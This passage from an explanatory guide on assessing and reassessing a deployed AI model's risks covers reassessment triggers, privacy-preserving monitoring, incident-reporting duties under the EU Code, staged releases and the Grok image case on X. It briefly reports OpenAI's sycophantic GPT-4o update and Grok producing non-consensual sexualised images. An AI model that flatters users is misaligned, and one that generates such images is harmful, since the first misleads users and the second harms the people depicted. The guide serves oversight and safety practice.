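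### Questions for a reviewer

A formal assessment can be hundreds of pages long and still have no influence on a release. A reviewer can learn a good deal from the answers to a few questions:

- What did the assessment change? If the developer would have released the same version on the same day without it, the reviewer should find out why.
- Which result would have stopped the release, and when did the board write that down?
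- What lies outside the boundary, and who assesses it?
- How many people does each rate represent, and how many could one error harm before somebody corrects it?
- Who is worse off, even if the average user is better off?
- Can someone outside the team reproduce one important number from the original data? The reviewer should choose the number.
- How accurate were the estimates for the previous version? A developer that has never checked has no good basis for its safety margin.
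- Who disagreed, and what happened next? In a large team, a complete absence of disagreement probably means that people didn't feel free to object or that nobody recorded it.

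## Updating the assessment as the deployment changes

The board's decision applies to one version of the assistant and its current users, and both can change within months. ChatGPT's search function, for example, had about 17% more EU users in one half-yearly count than in the previous one. To keep the assessment current, the developer can set reassessment triggers, which are changes or observations, specified in advance, that require it to redo part of the assessment.

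### What can change under the same name

The triggers in this table are for the invented assistant, and their numbers are only illustrations:

| What changes | What goes out of date | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Failure rates and forecasts | Any retraining, or new standing instructions that noticeably alter more than 1% of replies in a fixed test |
| Tools and memory | The boundary, the hazard analysis and tests on accounts without the feature | The assistant can read or do something it couldn't before, or the typical user's stored memory doubles |
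| Users | Exposure and the estimates of harm for each group | Weekly users grow by 20%, or teenagers go from 6% to 8% of users |
| Uses | The hazard list and the conversation sample behind it | Questions on a high-stakes subject grow by half in three months |
| Connected systems | Estimates of joint failures and outages | A customer that serves more than a million people builds the assistant into its own product |
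| Attackers | Estimates based on ordinary users | Somebody publishes a trick that gets past a safety filter in more than 1 in 10 attempts |
| The outside world | The answers that tests count as correct, and the background rates of illness | A medicines regulator changes its dose advice, or a large competitor shuts down |

The developer should choose these numbers so that the assessor redoes the estimate before a change could invalidate the original decision. Suppose the board set a limit of 50,000 extra postponed doctor's visits a year, and the upper end of its estimate was 40,000. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, 25% more users would bring the upper end to the limit. A trigger at 20% gives the assessor some time to redo the estimate before that happens.

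Changes in the outside world are easy to miss because the company itself has changed nothing. If a regulator halves the recommended dose of a children's cough medicine, the model's old answer becomes wrong immediately. If 2% of the 4 million weekly replies about children's doses concern that medicine, 80,000 replies a week will be out of date, and a test that still counts the old dose as correct will not detect the error.

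Each trigger also needs an owner who watches for it and a note of which parts of the assessment to redo. If more teenagers began using the system, the assessment would need new exposure figures and new estimates of harm to teenagers, but the analysis of how the memory software passes details to the model could stay as it is.

### Monitoring after release

Some triggers for updating the assessment are the developer's own decisions, but the developer has to watch for the others. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice suggests ways to monitor a model after release, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, monitoring public forums and analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy.

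In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for analysing conversations privately. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only a description of each group and its size. They don't see groups that come from too few accounts, because a small group might identify somebody. This is a good way to discover, for example, that many people have started asking about a new weight-loss drug.

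The same protection hides rare failures. If the minimum were 1,000 accounts, a dangerous mix-up that happened 100 times a week might never appear as a group. The developer can instead count failures it has already defined by running an automated grader over the conversations, as OpenAI did to check its deployment simulation after release. A few authorised staff would have to read some of the flagged conversations to find out how often the grader was wrong.

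Conversations rarely show what happened afterwards, so the developer also needs reports from people who might know. A parent can press a button to report a bad reply, but only if she realises it was bad. A nurse at a poison centre knows that the dose was wrong, but she has to ask where the person got it. Adding "Did you look this up, and where?" to the centre's form could connect the injury to the assistant. The question should cover websites and leaflets too, since asking only about AI would make the assistant look like a more common cause than it is.

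Outside researchers can look for effects that the developer hasn't considered or would prefer not to find. The Code gives independent evaluators access to models, while the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives approved researchers access to data about designated services. Mondaq lists this data access among ChatGPT's duties from January 2027. Researchers don't always get adequate access. The European Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 partly for this reason.

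### Finding a signal in drug-safety reports

Drug regulators have long had to learn from incomplete reports. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them spontaneous reports, which describe a suspected side effect without anyone having set up a study. The regulator doesn't know how many people took the drug without trouble, or how many fell ill and told nobody, so it can't calculate a rate. It can compare the mix of complaints, though. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

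PRR = (share of reports about this drug that mention the reaction) / (the same share for all other drugs)

The assistant's developer could use it to compare reports from people with memory switched on and off. Here is an invented month of reports:

| | Wrong dose for a child | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 12 | 600 | 2% |
| Memory off | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |

The ratio is 2 / 0.25 = 8. Under a widely used rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, a pattern should be investigated if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how poorly chance explains the difference, is at least 4. Here the chi-squared statistic is about 30. The developer should therefore look into memory and children's doses, but it can't conclude that memory makes a wrong dose eight times as likely, because people who turn on memory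 may have more children.

Even for medicines, most adverse reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. If people report 6% of wrong doses and 6% of all other problems, whether or not memory is on, the ratio stays at 8, but the 12 reports represent about 200 cases. In practice, people are more likely to report some problems than others. Suppose an annoying new reminder feature prompts another 2,400 complaints from people with memory on. The 12 wrong doses then make up only 0.4% of that group's reports, and the ratio falls to 1.6. The signal disappears even though just as many children got the wrong dose.

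Publicity can have the opposite effect. If a newspaper described one mix-up and three times as many people with memory turned on then reported theirs, the table would show 36 reports out of 624 and a ratio of 23, even though the assistant hadn't changed. Something like this happened in New Zealand with the thyroid drug Eltroxin. The authorities had received 14 reports about it in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients, they received more than 1,400 in 18 months. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) attributed much of the rise to media coverage.

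The assistant's developer should therefore record the date of each news story and look separately at the reports that arrived before it. It should also check a signal against evidence that doesn't depend on people's willingness to complain, such as a random sample of the assistant's replies about doses, marked by pharmacists.

### Updating an estimate during a staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and expands access if the results are good. The Code lists this as an example of a safety measure. To use the results well, the developer has to combine them with what it believed beforehand, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to do this.

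Suppose tests and experience with earlier versions led the developer to expect 1 serious failure per 100 million replies. It also has to decide how firmly it believes this. It gives the expectation the same weight as if it had already watched 200 million replies and seen 2 failures. It then releases the version to 1% of users, who receive 100 million replies in the first week, and finds 4 failures. The updated estimate adds the imagined observations to the real ones:

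updated rate = (2 + 4) / (200 million + 100 million) = 2 per 100 million

At 10 billion replies a week, full release would bring about 200 failures a week, twice the expected 100. The first week's data alone would give an estimate of 400, but four failures are too few to justify discarding what the developer knew before. The updated estimate still has a wide 95% range, from about 73 to 390 failures a week. If the board had set a limit of 150, the probability of exceeding it would have risen from 20% before the trial to 70% after it. The board should stop and find out what caused the four failures.

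The result depends on how much weight the developer gives its prior expectation. If the developer had weighted it as 20 failures in 2 billion replies, the same four failures would have raised the estimate only from 100 to about 114 a week. A manager who wants to launch could therefore dismiss almost any bad week by claiming to have been very confident beforehand. The developer should fix the weight before the trial and base it on how accurate its earlier forecasts were. A developer whose forecasts are often wrong by a factor of three should not use the larger weight.

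The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, that the developer notices all of them, and that the 1% resemble everyone else. If all four failures came from one family asking the same question repeatedly, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If the developer noticed only half of the failures, the real number in the first week was about eight. If the first users were volunteers who enjoy trying new software, they may include few of the worried parents who will use the version later. The developer should therefore choose the first accounts at random.

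### What staging can't reveal

A stage of a rollout can reveal only what the developer measures. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Even with good measures, a one-week stage is too short to reveal harms that take months to appear. After a week, the assistant has stored little about its users in memory, and someone it falsely reassured about a lump may still feel well.

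The developer can partly solve this problem by keeping a random 1% of users on the old version for a year after everyone else has switched. That leaves 5 million people for comparison, enough to measure slow effects with the study designs described earlier. However, the company has to keep the old version secure and up to date, and if the new version turns out to be safer, the people kept on the old one will have faced more risk than everyone else.

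Other effects appear only when most people have the new version. Suppose a parent checks the assistant's advice with a clinic that also uses the assistant, and the developer wants to know how often the clinic repeats the assistant's mistakes. If the developer gives the new version to 1% of accounts at random, both the parent and the clinic will have it in about 1 in 10,000 such pairs, compared with every pair after full release. The trial could therefore suggest that the clinic's second opinion catches mistakes that it would miss after full release.

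Switching whole towns instead of scattered accounts would solve that problem, because parents and their clinics would change together. But a trial in a few towns can't show what happens when the whole country depends on the service, or when its writing style appears in most of the text that future models learn from. Attackers also have little reason to study a version that hardly anyone uses, so a trial without attacks is weak evidence that the version can resist them. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring for these effects after full release and remain able to reverse the release.

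### Duties to update the assessment

Providers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter must monitor their models after release, including in their own products. They must also run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. Under the Code, these points can be based on, for example, time, computing power, user access or new abilities to act. A provider could therefore set a trigger at 600 million users, though the Code doesn't require this.

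A provider must update its pre-release report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for going ahead no longer holds. It has such grounds if, for example, a condition it named in the report comes true, the model or its use changes materially, the same or a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or better test methods cast doubt on the old results. If the provider is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. A developer that signed the Code would probably have to do this for the assistant's memory, since it changes what the model can draw on.

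Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months and review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months. But a provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act haven't changed. So if the assistant's model stayed the same while its users grew from 500 million to 800 million, the six-monthly update might not be due. The provider would still have to judge whether the growth was a material change in use. Outsiders could rarely check that judgement because the Code, as CSET points out, requires providers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions.

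The DSA doesn't have this gap, because it requires an assessment every year whether or not the provider has changed anything. It also requires one before the provider introduces critical new functions, but the provider makes the first judgement about which functions are critical.

Incident reports have much shorter deadlines. Under the Code, a provider must send a first report within a number of days after it learns that its model was involved, or after it has good reason to suspect so:

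| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include the root cause and any related pattern from monitoring, such as a series of near misses. The Code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

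These deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they start later for a company that doesn't look for injuries. The Code partly addresses this by having signatories review police reports, news and research, and tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident. For the invented assistant, that would mean giving the clinic's software supplier a direct contact before anything goes wrong. The Code also warns that records of the events leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone hears of it. For example, a developer that deletes conversations after 30 days may be unable to explain an overdose it learns about after 40 days.

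### Grok on X

X's use of the chatbot Grok is an example of a product that changed faster than its assessment. According to IT-Online, which published the Commission's announcement of its investigation, X has built Grok into its platform in various ways since 2024, for example to generate text and images. In September 2025 the Commission asked X for information about Grok, including about antisemitic content it had generated that summer. So X knew the regulator was worried about the chatbot months before the larger scandal.

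On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent on Newswav, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. Users only had to type an instruction such as "remove her clothes", The Journal reports. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the start of the flood of images to 31 December, when X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. X first limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, then added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

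The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group sampled 20,000 images, used AI to help classify them, and found that 12,995 were sexualised. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million images that Grok had made.

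The often-quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from the same estimate and must rest on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The figure covers images that appear to show children, which may not all meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The incident is serious even at the lower end of the range, which would mean an image of a child every 50 seconds. But people often leave out the uncertainty when they repeat the figures. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, gives both of the watchdog's totals as plain facts.

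Restricting the feature didn't remove the images it had already produced. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that images stayed available at their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two suspected failures. The first is that X didn't properly assess and reduce the risks of Grok's functions, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The second is that X didn't carry out a separate risk assessment and send it to the Commission before deploying functions with a critical impact on its risks. The Commission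 wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but that opening the case doesn't prejudge its outcome. It also extended an investigation it had opened in 2023 to cover X's plan to have a Grok-based system recommend posts.

The published evidence on prior assessment looks bad for X. Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of its three annual reports and, in one of them, called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" whose controls were working. She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Scott and Jahangir found that X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a problem with images that people make elsewhere. X might still argue that Grok could already generate images and that editing photographs was a small addition. The Commission would then have to decide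 when an addition becomes critical.

The case was still open in early December 2026. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 24 July, shows no preliminary findings on Grok. It records that the Commission accepted an action plan from X on 15 July, but doesn't link the plan to Grok. Ten months isn't unusually long for such a case. According to the same list, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu about 19 months after opening proceedings, and AliExpress after about 28 months. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports preliminary findings on Meta's assessment of scam advertisements, which came more than two and a half years after that investigation began. If X's case took as long as Temu's or AliExpress's, a decision would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

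Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation in January and had not reached a decision by mid-October. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) adds that Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented. The EU has meanwhile changed its law, and Help Net Security reports that a ban on AI systems that generate such material without consent was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

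A small staged release would very likely have revealed this hazard. If 1% of users had received the feature and used it in the same way, they would have made more than 2,700 sexualised images a day. The number might have been lower without the publicity from Musk's post, but a team reviewing even a few hundred of the results would have seen the problem. A trigger such as "users can now alter photographs of real people" would have required an assessment before the trial, because it depends on what people can do, not on whether the company considers the release important.

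Outsiders could measure the damage quickly because Grok posted its images in public. If the same feature had been part of a private assistant, the newspaper and the watchdog would have had no images to sample, and the developer might have been the only one able to measure the damage.

### Fixed intervals or triggers?

With a fixed interval, the developer has to reassess the system even if it believes that nothing has changed. This helps catch gradual changes that nobody would report as an event, such as users slowly coming to trust the assistant more. It also removes the temptation to call every change minor. But if assessments are yearly, the average time between a change and the next assessment is six months. X introduced the photo feature, faced worldwide criticism and restricted it, all within 16 days.

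Triggers are faster, but someone has to think of them in advance, and a series of small changes may not set them off. Suppose a 20% rise in a failure rate over the previous version triggers a reassessment, and five updates in a row each raise the rate by 15%. No single update triggers a reassessment, but together they double the rate (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). The developer should therefore compare each update with the version in the last full assessment. The second update would then trigger a reassessment, because the rate would be 32% higher than in that version.

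A developer needs both, and the two European regimes each combine them. It is harder to decide how sensitive the triggers should be. If the developer checks 200 measures every week, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by accident, it will get an average of two false alarms a week, or about 100 a year. After a few months, the people who receive them will probably stop taking them seriously. Testers and doctors will also have less time to look for new hazards if they keep repeating old tests. The Code allows providers to reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, which saves work, but a provider in a hurry may reuse parts that no longer are.

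For the assistant, it would be reasonable to run automated tests on every change, do a partial reassessment when a trigger is met, and do a full reassessment every year. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a trigger has been met and record the cases where they decide it hasn't. If a later incident involves one of those cases, the developer can check whether the trigger's limits were too loose.

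Safety corrections need a faster process. In the earlier fault tree, the painkiller mix-up led to 50 toddlers a week getting an adult dose. If the developer found a fix but held it back for a six-week assessment, another 300 toddlers would get an adult dose. The developer should be able to switch off a feature or restore an older version within hours, after a short check for side effects such as users believing that the assistant still remembers their allergies. It should then do the full assessment afterwards.
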